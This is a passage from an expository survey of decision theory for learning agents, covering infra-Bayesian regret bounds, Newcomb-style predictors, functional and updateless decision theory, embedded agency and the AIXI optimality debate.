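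In one of the thesis's examples, an algorithm sets the traffic lights each day in a city with three roads. One road leads from a residential neighbourhood to the beach, another from the neighbourhood to the cinema, and the third crosses both. The reward is minus the total time drivers spend waiting. The expected number of trips on the crossing road is an unknown constant, and so is the expected number of trips to the beach and the cinema combined. The split between beach and cinema trips may depend in any way on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. A hypothesis is a pair of values for the two constants, and its credal sets allow any split.

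Ordinary bandit methods don't fit this problem. Some assume each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards, but the division of trips changes from day to day. Others allow for an adversary but need either a finite number of arms or a regular relation between arm and reward. This problem has infinitely many settings, and drivers may abruptly change their habits when a red light passes a certain length.

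Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the outcomes so far. It selects the one with the highest guaranteed value and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the outcomes let it narrow the set substantially. The agent is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about whatever that hypothesis leaves open. If the outcomes fit the selected hypothesis, the agent gets at least roughly the reward it guarantees. Otherwise, the outcomes help the agent narrow the set.

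The main theorem covers hypotheses that consist of linear equations for the average outcome. Apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term, regret after N rounds is at most of the order of

R · S⁻¹ · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N.

D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and D_W is the number of equations in each. S is the sine of an angle and is close to zero when the equations only graze the edge of the set of possible outcomes. R is a scale factor that depends on how the equations vary from arm to arm. The number of arms does not appear in the bound, so it can be infinite. Because of the square root, playing four times as many rounds halves the bound on the average shortfall.

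Regret can grow much more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of N, if misleading hypotheses are easy to detect. A hypothesis is misleading if it guarantees at least as much as the true one but recommends an inferior arm. For every such hypothesis, the average outcomes it allows for that arm must differ from those the true hypothesis allows by at least some fixed gap.

Kosoy also proved lower bounds that hold for every algorithm. Linear bandits with a fixed average reward for each arm are a special case, and an earlier theorem about them implies that the bound must grow at least as fast as D_Z · √N. Two further constructions show that no bound of this form can leave out R or S. The construction for S also shows a limit on the kind of partial knowledge an agent can learn. If hypotheses are inequalities instead of equations, each placing the average outcome only on one side of a plane, regret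 can grow as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)) in D dimensions. With 21 dimensions that is N^0.9, so a tenfold reduction in the average shortfall would take about 10 billion times as many rounds.

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to arbitrary classes of hypotheses. Their central quantity is the decision-estimation coefficient, adapted from earlier work on single-valued models. A good action should either earn a high reward or help distinguish between hypotheses. The coefficient measures how much reward an agent must forgo when it faces hypotheses that match its current predictions to within a small distance ε. This distance is measured in one direction only, because a hypothesis with large credal sets can match many different predictions.

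The class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the agent can estimate outcomes well enough. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class. The theory is less exact about how fast the agent learns. When the coefficient shrinks as the square root of ε, the lower bound on regret grows as T^(1/2), while the upper bound, leaving out the part due to estimation, grows as T^(3/4).

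Appel and Kosoy's estimation method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that reliably profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions fall outside the hypothesis's credal sets. Another bettor profits if the market overestimates the agent's reward. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, which prevents any bettor from profiting indefinitely. Neither kind of error can therefore persist.

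For linear problems, this approach replaces the factor D_Z² in the earlier bound with D_Z. It also covers problems in which actions have lasting effects, such as robust Markov decision processes, where each action in each state has a credal set for the reward and the next state. With H steps per episode, n states and k actions, Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of about H · √(n³kT) after T episodes. The best previous bound grew as T^(2/3). If we adjust for a difference in how the two results scale rewards and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only once T exceeds n⁷k, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions.

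### Newcomb's problem and impossible predictions

A law assigns a credal set to each policy, so it can represent an environment that responds to the policy. In Newcomb's problem, the law can make the chance of finding the million depend on the policy, so the agent takes only box B. An expected utility maximiser that evaluates policies does the same.

If the agent knows only that box B is either full or empty and that the predictor never errs, it can use the Nirvana trick to build a law of this kind from environments that respond only to actions. In one environment, box B is full because the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. In another, box B is empty because the predictor expected the agent to take both. The trick gives the agent infinite reward, or the highest reward possible, whenever its action contradicts the prediction.

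| Policy | Box B full | Box B empty | Minimum without the trick | Minimum with the trick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 (impossible, so counted as infinite) | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 (impossible, so counted as infinite) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The infinite rewards for impossible cases never affect a score, because a maxmin agent looks only at the lowest entry in each row. Each policy's score is therefore its value when the predictor is right. This would not work for an expected utility maximiser that gave each prediction a fixed positive probability, because both policies would then have infinite expected utility.

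If the predictor is fallible, a wrong prediction is possible, so the trick has to apply instead to the policy the predictor read, before any error occurred. In one environment the predictor reads a policy of taking only box B, and in the other it reads a policy of taking both boxes. Each environment includes a small chance that the prediction is then wrong, and the agent still takes only box B if that chance is low enough.

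The trick also works only if the agent's actions can contradict a wrong prediction. If the contents of the box depend on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises, no action can contradict the prediction, so the trick excludes nothing. A law defined directly on policies doesn't have this limitation, because a policy includes the agent's responses to situations that never arise.

Credal sets become useful in Newcomb's problem when the agent cannot model the predictor in detail, for example when the predictor is a program that can run the agent but is too large for the agent to run.

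### A working agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they call the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. The agent uses reinforcement learning (RL), which means it learns to act from rewards. It stores its beliefs as a finite list of weighted probability distributions, each with an added constant that the update rule needs. It keeps only the corners of each set, because the lowest expected reward always occurs at one of them. Each round, it calculates the lowest expected reward of every policy on a finite list, follows the policy for which it is highest, and updates its beliefs.

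The researchers first checked that the agent behaves like a Bayesian when there is no ambiguity. They gave it and a Bayesian agent the same hypotheses and prior in four two-armed bandit environments. With the same random seeds, the two agents made identical choices and had identical regret.

In the next environment, each of two arms had a chance of giving a reward of 1 that could change on every step, and an adversary could control the changes. The chance stayed between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain that both chances were at particular ends of their ranges, and some of these agents always pulled arm 1. Given these limits, the infra-Bayesian agent can fall behind the better arm by at most 0.3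 per step (0.7 against 0.4), while an agent that always pulls arm 1 can fall behind by as much as 0.5 (0.8 against 0.3). The comparison is weak evidence about Bayesian agents in general because, as the researchers acknowledge, one with a uniform prior over the same ranges would also pull arm 2.

In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The predictor read the agent's policy, which could be random, and its accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. Taking only the opaque box is optimal when accuracy is above 55%, and taking both is optimal below that. The agent made the optimal choice throughout this range. But it had been given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, no ambiguity to resolve and no need for the Nirvana trick. The researchers contrast the agent with causal decision theory,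 which counts only what a choice causes and so favours taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory, which treats the choice as evidence about the prediction, leads to the same choices as the agent's here, though they argue that it does so for the wrong reason.

The last experiment involved a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. The 0.7 arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000 if the world was risky, but not if it was safe. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm was the 0.7 arm, but not to whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents had a prior for both. Some of them always took the arm with the highest expected reward ("greedy"), and others used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true.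 Regret is the gap from the best policy for someone who knows the true world. The reported regrets imply that the chance of the loss was 1% per pull and that each run lasted 100 rounds.

| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
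| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent matched the greedy Bayesian with the correct prior and did far better than the Bayesians with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, which was 99 times that of the greedy Bayesian. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means 99 such pulls in 100 rounds. The agent learnt which arm gave the higher reward, then avoided that arm in case it was trapped.

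This is evidence that a badly wrong prior is harmful, but it doesn't count against using a prior at all. Once a Bayesian knows which arm gives the higher reward, that arm's expected reward is 0.7 − 10q, where q is the probability that the world is risky. This exceeds the other arm's 0.3 only if q is below 4%, so a Bayesian with a prior of, say, 10% would have been cautious too. The experiment also doesn't test what happens when realizability fails, because the Bayesian agents' hypotheses always included the true world, though sometimes with little weight.

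Aryal and colleagues list further restrictions. The agent handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting state, so its actions never change the situation it faces next. Its worst-case regret also grows in proportion to time. In the bandit with changing chances, this growth depends partly on the benchmark used to measure regret. The agent can earn 0.3 less per step than the better arm indefinitely, but on average it never earns less than the 0.4 that its hypothesis guarantees.

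### Pessimism

The trap experiment illustrates the most common complaint about the theory, that an agent that prepares for the worst will waste its opportunities. Appel and Kosoy answer that an algorithm with low regret for every hypothesis in its class must do at least about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. It therefore exploits any regularity that some hypothesis describes, even if other true hypotheses guarantee much less.

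Whether an agent is too pessimistic thus depends on its hypotheses. In the bandit with changing chances, the agent had only one hypothesis, the two ranges, and would have kept pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 had paid off 70% of the time for a million rounds. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, because an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its chance whenever the agent chose it. But suppose the agent also had the hypothesis that arm 1's chance of paying is always at least 0.65. An algorithm with low regret would then end up earning about 0.65 per round or more if that hypothesis were true, and still close to 0.4 if it were false.

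Such an algorithm already exists for problems like this one. Kosoy and Pathak point out that, with finitely many arms, robust bandits reduce to adversarial bandits, for which the standard method Exp3 has regret of order √T. Exp3 picks arms at random, favouring those that have given high rewards. It would have been a stronger benchmark for the infra-Bayesian agent than the Bayesians with fixed beliefs, because its worst-case regret per round tends to zero and it can switch to arm 1 if that arm consistently gives higher rewards.

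The reply is weaker when a single mistake can be very harmful, because an agent has to try the higher-reward arm to learn that it is safe. In the trap experiment, someone has to decide whether learning this is worth a 1% risk of losing 1,000. A bound on long-run regret doesn't settle that question for an agent with only 100 rounds to play.

### Computational cost

An agent that cannot simulate its world may not be able to compute a worst case over many possible worlds either. Kosoy's thesis left open how much computation its algorithm needs, and Appel and Kosoy say that theirs is not efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found a case where the computation is efficient, in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that stays clear of the ball's edge by a fixed margin.

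Their algorithm stores what it has learnt as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that covers the combinations of arm and average outcome it has reason to expect. It scores each arm by the lowest value, over all outcomes, of the reward plus a penalty for outcomes far outside the ellipsoid. It plays the arm with the highest score until the average outcome strays too far, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again, which happens only about log T times. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret is of order √T, the best possible rate, and the running time is polynomial in T and the size of the problem. Kosoy and Pathak disclose that the language model GPT-6 Astra improved their original bound of T^(2/3) to √T and that language models drafted the appendix proofs from their notes.

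Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, which means researchers widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. Examples include replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, and letting the arms form a general polytope. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard. Other approaches that drop realizability face similar difficulties, because many natural prediction problems that are easy to learn with realizability are intractable without it.

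### Where the hypotheses come from

The theorems apply to a given class of hypotheses, which the designer must choose. For the traffic lights, Kosoy suggests starting with an analytical model or a simulation that has unknown parameters. Parameters that stay roughly constant define the hypotheses, and the adversary sets those that change unpredictably. Appel and Kosoy make a similar division in an example where a household robot can have ordinary probabilities for how objects move but only credal sets for how people behave.

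A vaguer hypothesis is more likely to be true, but it guarantees less. The vaguest hypothesis allows every distribution, whatever the agent does. It is always true, so any class that includes it contains a true hypothesis, but it guarantees only the reward of the best action in the worst possible outcome. Kosoy's result about inequalities also shows that a hypothesis can be easy to state without being learnable.

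Infra-Bayesianism therefore covers both kinds of agent, but only relative to the hypotheses they begin with. A Bayesian and a maxmin agent can both follow its rule and still choose differently in the same environment, because their credal sets differ. Unlike the axioms for the maxmin rule, the theory gives a reason to prefer some credal sets to others before any choice is made. If an agent's hypotheses all give exact probabilities and are all false, no regret bound applies to it. An agent that replaced them with true but partial hypotheses would gain a bound whenever the new class was learnable.

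## The argument that the best policy depends on an environment that can read the agent's program

An infra-Bayesian regret bound compares an agent's performance with the performance that a true hypothesis guarantees. A more ambitious standard would require the agent's program to do at least as well as every other program in every environment. No program can meet this standard if environments can read the agent's program.

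### An environment that pays every program but one

For any program p, we can define an environment that reads the agent's code and gives a reward of 0 if the code is p and 1 otherwise, so p does worse there than every other program. A program that maximises expected utility therefore does worse than a maxmin program in the environment that gives 0 to the first program, and better in the environment that gives 0 to the second.

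No program is best in every ordinary environment either, but only because agents lack information. If the left lever pays in one environment and the right lever pays in another, an agent that can't tell them apart has no first move that is right in both. Telling the agent which environment it is in would solve the problem. In the punishing environment, p earns nothing even if it knows exactly how that environment works, because none of its actions affects the payment. Imitating a successful program wouldn't help either, since p already acts the same in every situation as a copy of itself with one variable renamed, and that copy collects the 1.

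The argument proves that no program dominates all the others, but it doesn't rule out a program that is best on average or best within a smaller class of environments.

| Environment | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punishes A | 0 | 1 |
| Punishes B | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, the two punishing environments cancel out, and A averages 0.67 against 0.5 for B. If the environment that punishes A has a weight of 0.6 and the others have 0.2 each, B averages 0.7 against 0.4 for A. So one program can be best on average, but which one depends on the weights, and any choice of weights over all environments needs a separate justification. If the class contains only the ordinary environment, A is better.

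In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) describe environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would hypothetically do. They argue that an agent has to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments, so its average score can be used to measure self-reflection.

If every punishing environment is allowed, the maxmin rule can't rank the programs, because each one's lowest payoff is 0. Minimax regret also produces a tie, because each program gets 1 less than its rivals in the environment that punishes it. An expected utility maximiser can rank the programs, but the ranking depends on the weights it gives the environments. The maxmin rule can guide the choice only if some environments are excluded.

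### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, accept that "no one decision theory outperforms all others in all settings". They propose judging theories only on fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. If U(p) is the payoff to program p, the second condition requires U(p) = U(q) whenever p and q behave the same way in the problem. The program-punishing environment violates this condition because p and its copy with the renamed variable get different payoffs.

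Newcomb's problem passes this test, although some defenders of taking both boxes say that its predictor rewards irrationality, so the fact that two-boxers end up poorer is no evidence against their reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an environment can reward a bad rule. For example, "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet, does very well if a predictor rewards exactly the agents that follow it. But Newcomb's predictor pays any agent that predictably takes one box, whatever its reasons, and any agent can take one box.

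In a fair problem, where the payoff depends only on the agent's policy, an agent that knows each policy's payoff and picks the policy with the highest one does at least as well as any other agent. This is almost true by definition, so most of the difficulty lies in defining fairness.

Suppose a mind reader pays an agent $1,000,000 if and only if she predicts that it would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Her payment depends on what the agent would do, not on how it reasons, so she isn't punishing it for the program it runs. But nothing the agent does in front of her affects the payment. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as a case in which no decision theory is safe, and their definition excludes it because the payment depends on the agent's behaviour in a different problem.

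That verdict depends on which encounters count as part of the same problem. Suppose an agent knows in advance that it will face both Newcomb's predictor and the mind reader, and that both are always right. If its policy is to take only box B, it gets $1,000,000 from the predictor and nothing from the mind reader. If its policy is to take both boxes, it gets $1,000 from the predictor and $1,000,000 from the mind reader, which is $1,000 more in total. If the two encounters count as a single problem, the problem is fair and the agent should take both boxes. The mind reader is unfair only to an agent that chose its policy for the boxes without knowing about her.

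A footnote in the same paper raises a harder case. Fiona follows functional decision theory and Carl follows causal decision theory. Someone owns a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. The payoffs seem to depend on actions alone. If the copy goes left, then going left loses and going right wins, whoever does it. Carl may win, but Fiona always loses, because the copy does whatever she does. She is in the same position as the agent whose guesses a machine predicted by running its program. (If Fiona and the copy could toss separate coins, she would win half the time.)

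Yudkowsky and Soares regard this game as unfair to Fiona and suggest comparing her result with Carl's in a game where players must act differently from Carl. They don't know whether every problem has such a matching game, or how to construct one in general. Without a precise definition of fairness, nobody can prove their claim that functional decision theory matches or beats every rival in fair problems. They base the claim on the examples they worked through and on their failure to find a counterexample.

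### From actions to policies and program outputs

To do well against a predictor, an agent has to let the prediction vary with the choice when it compares its options. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) describes how a program, S, could do this. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output. The world is another program, which may call S in several places or call a different subroutine that always gives the same answers as S. For each possible output, S works out how the world would run if S returned that output on X. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

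Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100 and faces a fair coin flip. On heads, someone asks it for the $100. On tails, it receives $10,000 if a predictor concludes that it would have paid on heads. If the predictor is always right, a program that pays ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, for an average of $5,050, while a program that refuses has $100 either way. Paying has the higher average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time.

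An agent that sees heads and updates its probabilities in the usual way gives tails a probability of zero, so it considers only the cost of paying and refuses. S keeps both results in its calculation instead of updating, and ignores a world only if its own output makes no difference there. The approach later became known as updateless decision theory.

A program that chooses each output separately can still fail. Suppose two copies of a program receive the inputs 1 and 2, and both win if they press different buttons. Neither input alone gives a reason to prefer one button. A program that chooses a whole policy can choose to press left on 1 and right on 2, so both copies win. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of their theory that chooses policies, although they think the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents.

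Functional decision theory treats an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function. Two working calculators that add the same numbers will agree, however far apart they are, because they compute the same function. An agent and an accurate model of it agree for the same reason. When an agent following the theory considers a different choice, it imagines the function returning a different output, works out what would change as a result, and holds everything else fixed.

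Evidential decision theory picks the action that the agent would consider the best news to learn it had taken. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the three theories on Newcomb's problem and two others. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and develop cancer. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take it to the city only if she predicts it will pay her $1,000 once there.

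| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Parfit's hitchhiker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | Takes both boxes | Smokes | Doesn't pay, so the driver leaves it behind |
| Evidential | Takes only box B | Doesn't smoke | Doesn't pay, so the driver leaves it behind |
| Functional | Takes only box B | Smokes | Pays and survives |

The functional agent smokes because the lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision function, so a different decision wouldn't change whether the agent has the lesion. The driver's prediction, however, does depend on that function.

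All three theories maximise expected utility but differ in the hypothetical situations they use to calculate it. A maxmin agent could use the same hypotheticals with a credal set. If the chance of tails in counterfactual mugging lies anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, the lowest expected value of paying is 0.3 × $10,100 = $3,030. Refusing is worth $100, so a maxmin agent that evaluates policies also pays.

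The two kinds of agent can still disagree when they are unsure how reliable a predictor is. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who threatens to release information that would cost the agent $1,000,000 unless it pays $1,000, and who makes the threat only if she predicts that it will pay. An agent that would pay always loses $1,000. An agent that would refuse loses $1,000,000 whenever the blackmailer mistakenly expects payment, so refusing is better on average if she makes that mistake less than 0.1% of the time. Suppose the agent knows only that the chance of a mistake is between 0.05% and 0.2%. A maxmin agent pays, because refusing could cost it $2,000 on average. An expected utility maximiser that puts the chance at 0.08% refuses. Both agents let the prediction depend on their policy, and they disagree because they treat ambiguity differently, as they did with the urn.

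Dai left open how an agent should handle uncertainty about mathematics, including what its own output implies, and called expected utility a "temporary placeholder" for the answer. Functional decision theory has a related difficulty. A deterministic function has only one output for a given input, so supposing a different output means supposing something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the lack of an account of such suppositions the main drawback of their theory relative to causal decision theory. They reply that mathematicians reason well enough about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions. This makes it plausible that an account exists, but a programmer would still need one to build the agent.

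### Action theory, policy theory and agent theory

The punishing environment and Newcomb's predictor respond to different facts about an agent. Cole Wyeth's *action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* sorts theories of choice by how much of the agent the environment can respond to.

| Level | What the theory selects | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action theory | The best action, when only actions affect the environment | Betting on an urn |
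| Policy theory | The best policy, when the environment may read the policy | Newcomb's problem |
| Agent theory | The best agent to build, when the agent is a physical part of the world | Choosing a program for a particular machine |

Fair problems belong at the second level, because any two programs with the same policy get the same result. The environment that punishes certain programs belongs at the third level, where the code itself matters. A computer that overheats when a program runs for too long also belongs there, and it is a far less contrived example of two programs with the same policy getting different results.

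*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the third level with two characters. Alexei is outside his environment, sends it actions, and gets observations and rewards back. Emmy is part of her environment, and her own subsystems may end up working against her goals. She can't treat the environment as a function that takes her action as input, because it already contains the process by which she chooses.

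Wyeth doesn't think anyone has found a general solution at the policy level. Updateless and functional decision theory describe what a solution should do, but the first needs a way to handle mathematical uncertainty and the second needs an account of impossible suppositions.

### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

Most artificial agents that learn from rewards work at the level of actions. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied such agents in environments that respond to their policies. In their model, rewards and transitions between states depend on the current state, the action and the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. The agent's code has no other influence, so these problems are fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, at least as far as payoffs go.

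One of their examples is a self-driving car. Suppose its makers let it choose at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive style, and other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. Careful driving might turn out better, since it prevents accidents and adds little time to journeys. But if the makers deploy thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn this and cut in front of them. Journeys then take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment doesn't measure this effect, because it tests careful driving only when other drivers can't predict it.

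Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which keep an estimate of how much reward each action brings and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. The main theorem concerns agents that eventually almost always choose an action whose estimated value is highest or nearly so, and whose estimates become accurate if their policy converges. If such an agent's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one. Otherwise the agent would eventually estimate that some other action was better and move away from the policy.

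Bell and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor reads the agent's probabilities. Let x be the chance that the agent takes only the opaque box. On average, taking that box alone pays 10x and taking both pays 10x + 5. Taking both pays 5 more whatever x is, so the only ratifiable policy is to take both every time, which earns 5. The average reward of a policy is 5 + 5x, so the best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10, but the learner can never converge to it.

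Two other examples show that ratifiable policies are not always bad. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will visit, and the agent survives only if it goes to the other. In the coordination game, the agent plays against an opponent who draws its action from the same policy. Each player gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise.

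| Problem | Ratifiable policies (average reward) | Best policy (average reward) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | Always take both boxes (5) | Always take one box (10) |
| Death in Damascus | Visit each city half the time (5) | Visit each city half the time (5) |
| Coordination game | Always a (2); always b (1); a with chance 1/3 (2/3) | Always a (2) |

Every environment whose rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy has a ratifiable policy, but a learner may not reach it. The common ε-greedy method takes the action with the highest estimate except for occasional random exploration. It never chooses evenly between two cities, so it can't converge in Death in Damascus. Softmax methods, which choose each action with a probability that rises with its estimate, can mix evenly. In simulations of a variant of Death in Damascus, they reliably reached the best policy as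 long as their randomness decreased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which softmax learners almost surely never settle. Its only ratifiable policy chooses all three equally often, and a learner near that policy tends to drift away from it.

An environment that responds to the policy can also make an expected utility maximiser act like a maxmin agent. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors for one point against an opponent who knows its policy and plays a best reply. The average reward of each policy is then its worst case over the opponent's moves, which is a loss of one point for always playing rock and zero for playing all three equally often. The expected utility maximiser therefore ranks the policies the same way as a maxmin agent that has no idea what its opponent will do, although it faces no ambiguity, because the opponent's reply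 makes the worst case happen. In any game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a policy is ratifiable against such an opponent only if it maximises the agent's guaranteed reward. Bell and colleagues note that some value-based learners do find the even mixture in rock-paper-scissors.

These results don't cover agents that assign values to whole policies. Such an agent could compare "always take one box" with "always take both" directly, and Bell and colleagues cite earlier work that found such agents converge to the best policy they consider. This approach is difficult in practice because there are far more policies than actions. Aryal and colleagues cite the ratifiability result as a reason for evaluating policies more directly, which their infra-Bayesian agent does.

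### Agents that predict their own actions

Another approach drops the boundary between the agent and the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes Bayesian agents whose hypotheses are about whole universes, including the agent's own policy. The agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

An agent's choice can give it evidence about other agents. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that regards its own policy as separate from the world defects, while one that considers universes in which the two programs are alike treats its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates. This is evidential decision theory, and the agent infers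 the link between the programs from its beliefs, without having to read the other's code.

The main result is that such agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. The word "subjective" matters because experience corrects an agent's predictions about what it actually does and sees, but an agent that never cooperates may never learn what would have happened if it had.

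The theorem also assumes realizability, which is harder to satisfy here because the true universe contains the agent. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy it by giving agents access to a reflective oracle, which can answer questions even about programs that consult it. Their prior covers all computable universes and favours those with short descriptions. A universe with two similar agents is shorter to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so the prior leads agents to expect others to resemble them. No physical machine could run these agents. They also use a single distribution over universes, so the framework extends expected utility maximisation to agents inside their world but does not address ambiguity.

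In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) examines a similar agent and finds a use for self-prediction that doesn't involve copies. A robot that cleans a nuclear site may enter rooms where radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. A robot that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves in those rooms, whereas one that only plans its actions would keep going back in, intending to behave properly each time.

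Self-prediction can also make an agent distrust itself needlessly. In Wyeth's "sink or swim" example, an agent wants to reach another island and swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to drown. Reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put 0 and drowning −99. An agent that plans only its next action and predicts the later ones will jump in only if it thinks it is more than 99% likely to choose to swim. If it starts out less confident, it stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum. An agent that planned the whole crossing would jump, but it would be assuming control over its later actions, which the robot in the irradiated room doesn't have.

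## What optimal across all environments can mean without limits on computation

Suppose that agents can compute anything they need and that environments respond only to actions, so no agent is penalised for the program it runs. To identify the best policy across all environments, a theory still needs a rule for ranking policies by their scores in all of them.

| Policy | Score in environment 1 | Score in environment 2 | Average with equal weights | Lowest score |
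| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.4 |

Policy A has the higher average score whenever environment 1 has a weight above 1/3, while B has the higher minimum score. Randomising between the policies doesn't make the two rules agree, because any chance of following A lowers the score in environment 2, where the minimum occurs. Minimax regret favours A, which falls short of the better policy by at most 0.2, whereas B falls short by up to 0.4.

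The dispute over the urn recurs here, with environments in place of states. Defining the optimal policy as the one with the highest average score already favours the expected utility maximiser, and defining it by the highest guaranteed score favours the maxmin agent, so neither definition can settle which kind of agent is right. Under a neutral standard, we would have to compare policies without averaging their scores or taking the minimum.

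### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure

The best-known definition uses an average. In 2000 Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, an idealised agent that learns to act in an unknown computable environment. On each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The value V(π, ν) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment ν, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled so that the highest possible value is 1.

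AIXI gives each environment ν a prior weight of 2^(−K(ν)). K(ν) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal machine (a computer that can run any program). An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the other's weight. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward.

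Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure of intelligence for arbitrary machines. With the same weights, a policy's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν), summed over all computable environments ν.

AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. It maximises expected utility under a particular prior and is optimal given that prior, just as the cook's decision about the egg is optimal given the probability the cook has settled on.

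In a message quoted by Dai (2002) in *Re: decision theory papers*, Hutter described his decision maker as making "optimal decisions in any environment" with a computable probability distribution. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), who include Hutter and Legg, state the result more carefully in *From AGI to ASI*. They say that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, though AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment. They acknowledge that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for a system that has to work in ours, but restricting the class of worlds would require strong extra assumptions.

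### Undominated policies

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This standard doesn't require weighting the environments, and AIXI meets it. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every other policy meets it too, if the class of environments includes all computable ones.

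To dominate policy π, a rival policy must take a different action from π after some history that both could produce. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for π, which replays that history and then checks the agent's next action. The agent gets a reward of 1 forever if it takes the action π would take, and 0 forever otherwise. π beats the rival in this environment, so the rival doesn't dominate it. The buddy environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program has to store only one finite history and one action.

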